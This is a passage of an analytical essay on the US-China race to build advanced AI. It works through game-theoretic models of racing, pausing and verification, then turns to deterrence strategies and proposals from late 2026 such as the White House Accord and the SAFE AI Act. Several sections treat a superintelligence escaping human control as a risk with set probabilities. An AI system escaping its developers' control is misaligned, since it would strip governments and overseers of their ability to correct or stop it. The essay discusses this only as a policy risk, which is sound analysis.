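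They see other dangers in a race besides the risk of attack. An AI able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and if its abilities grew fast enough to outrun all competitors, there would be little time to develop safeguards. Even if the winning government kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would gain power over their own country as well as others, and could use it to stage a coup, even in a democracy.

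Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with simple payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better to hold back as long as it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that the other will too, so verification could be quite unreliable and still work. But if a lone racer got 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

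One of their examples shows why a government might race even though it recognises the danger. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence it built would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds the system. An agreement would change its choice only by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent.

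### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition that separates the two kinds of game. Two equal countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. Acceleration by either side causes an expected harm H to both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

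(0.5 − x)(A − B) > H

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If H is larger, both countries can settle on the baseline pace and neither gains by leaving it.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, which makes the left side 16. The table gives one country's average payoff when the harm is 10 and when it is 25.

| What the two countries do | Harm of 10 | Harm of 25 |
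|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Only the other accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When the harm is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the harm is 25, each country does better by holding back if the other does, but also by accelerating if the other accelerates. In that case, a country would have to be at least 64 per cent confident of the other's restraint before holding back, far more than the 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example. The quality of verification needed therefore depends heavily on what each government thinks it could win.

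In a second version, the countries choose again each round until somebody builds AGI, and they earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. This can sustain cooperation even when the harm is only 10. If there is a 90 per cent chance that no AGI appears in a given round, each country keeps to the baseline pace as long as doing so earns it at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 6. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. In practice, however, accelerating may earn more than keeping to the baseline pace, since a company that accelerates has better models to sell.

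Abraham and colleagues also consider a threat to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. The threat works only if cheating is visible, and it becomes useless once the cheater has AGI, because that ends the game. They assume that both countries are equally placed and judge the risks alike, which may not be true of a leader and a country struggling to catch up.

### When a moratorium serves both sides

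In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. They chose 15 per cent after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, but stress that such estimates are very uncertain. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both sides lose C, which can exceed anything they might win.

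Their model produces four situations:

- Safe harmony: both states fear catastrophe enough to pause.
- Preemption: both race because each fears the other's victory more.
- Trust: each will pause if it expects the other to.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

When the leader is ahead, the follower is the harder one to persuade. Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both do the same thing, s the safety of racing (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. If the leader pauses, the follower will do so too only if

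C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

With σ at 0.1, the follower's pause requires a catastrophe at least this costly, as a multiple of the value of a safe win:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Even race | Leader has a 73% chance | Leader has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the loser gets nothing) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A large lead makes a moratorium harder to agree on, because a follower that is likely to lose gives up its best chance by pausing. A credible inclusive pledge would help by reducing W. If the loser could count on 30 per cent of the value of winning, a follower facing an 88 per cent favourite would pause to avoid a catastrophe worth at least 2.2, down from 3.6. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome.

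The moratorium in this model makes the race safer but does not end it, and the leader is still more likely to win. In the top right case, the follower's expected payoff from a mutual pause is only 0.12. The follower cannot sabotage the leader in the model, but a real state in that position might. An agreement would remove the motive for sabotage only if it also settled who may resume the work and on what terms.

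Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 and an October 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proved safe. Some of their evidence has weakened. For example, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety in January 2025. The surveys of the general public they cite are mostly American, while a moratorium needs the Chinese government to see the danger too.

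### Strategies that need no treaty

If governments cannot verify a treaty, they might still make preventive attack less attractive. Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", under which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and would avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggested they wanted to subjugate others. Mazarr also wants the United States to watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and protect American society against AI-assisted attacks and accidents.

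A promise not to attack raises the same commitment problem as the leader's pledge, because a frightened state could break it. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. He also relies on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate, as in the Cold War, and on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive slowly and unevenly. He concedes that governments might behave quite differently if one breakthrough threatened strategic defeat.

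Under Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, and keep as many options as possible for a world with advanced AI. This would protect the United States whether it was ahead or behind, and it wouldn't need anyone else's consent. But if the leader only protects its own project, the rival has as much to fear as before and is less able to act on that fear.

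Both strategies reduce the power shift more when the side that is behind adopts them. In the running example, the declining side attacks if the leader's later chance of victory will exceed about 0.45. If it could keep that chance below this level by hiding missile launchers and protecting its command networks, it would have no reason to attack. Fearon expects threatened nuclear states to do this and thinks it can work, though he warns that the resulting arms build-up could also be dangerous. A leader that wanted peace would have to tolerate these defences, even though they reduced what it could gain from its AI.

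### The proposals of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and politicians proposed several plans to control the pace of AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

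The waiting period would do the most to reduce a rival's fear of a sudden power shift. If the leader needed four such steps to reach superintelligence, the waits would add eight to twelve months, which is longer than the seven months Chinese models have trailed on average. A rival could use that time to catch up or to protect its deterrent. But it would have to trust American officials to enforce the rule, and Congress could repeal it if China caught up. Evaluators inside the laboratories would report to Washington, not Beijing. Government power over training might even strengthen the suspicion that the companies' AI belongs to the American state.

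On September 29 President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps address accidents, which a rival also fears. In the earlier example, a 15 per cent chance that the leader would lose control of its AI brought the rival's total risk to 23.5 per cent. If better safety halved that chance, the total would fall to about 17 per cent, low enough for the rival to wait. But the rival would have to believe the auditors, who would do nothing about deliberate betrayal.

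Congress has not passed any of the stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence in the United States. The ban would end the American bid for dominance, but the US government would still fear a Chinese one.

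China is not a party to the Accord, and the American bills would not bind it. It has joined the United States in the dialogue and incident channel set up in September and in the November agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but neither limits how fast the two countries develop AI. Britain plans to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The British prime minister's office describes it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) as covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. China, a G20 member, could sign, but the published outline does not limit the pace of development either. If Congress gave the American government power to impose such a limit, American negotiators could offer to use it in exchange for a matching Chinese limit.
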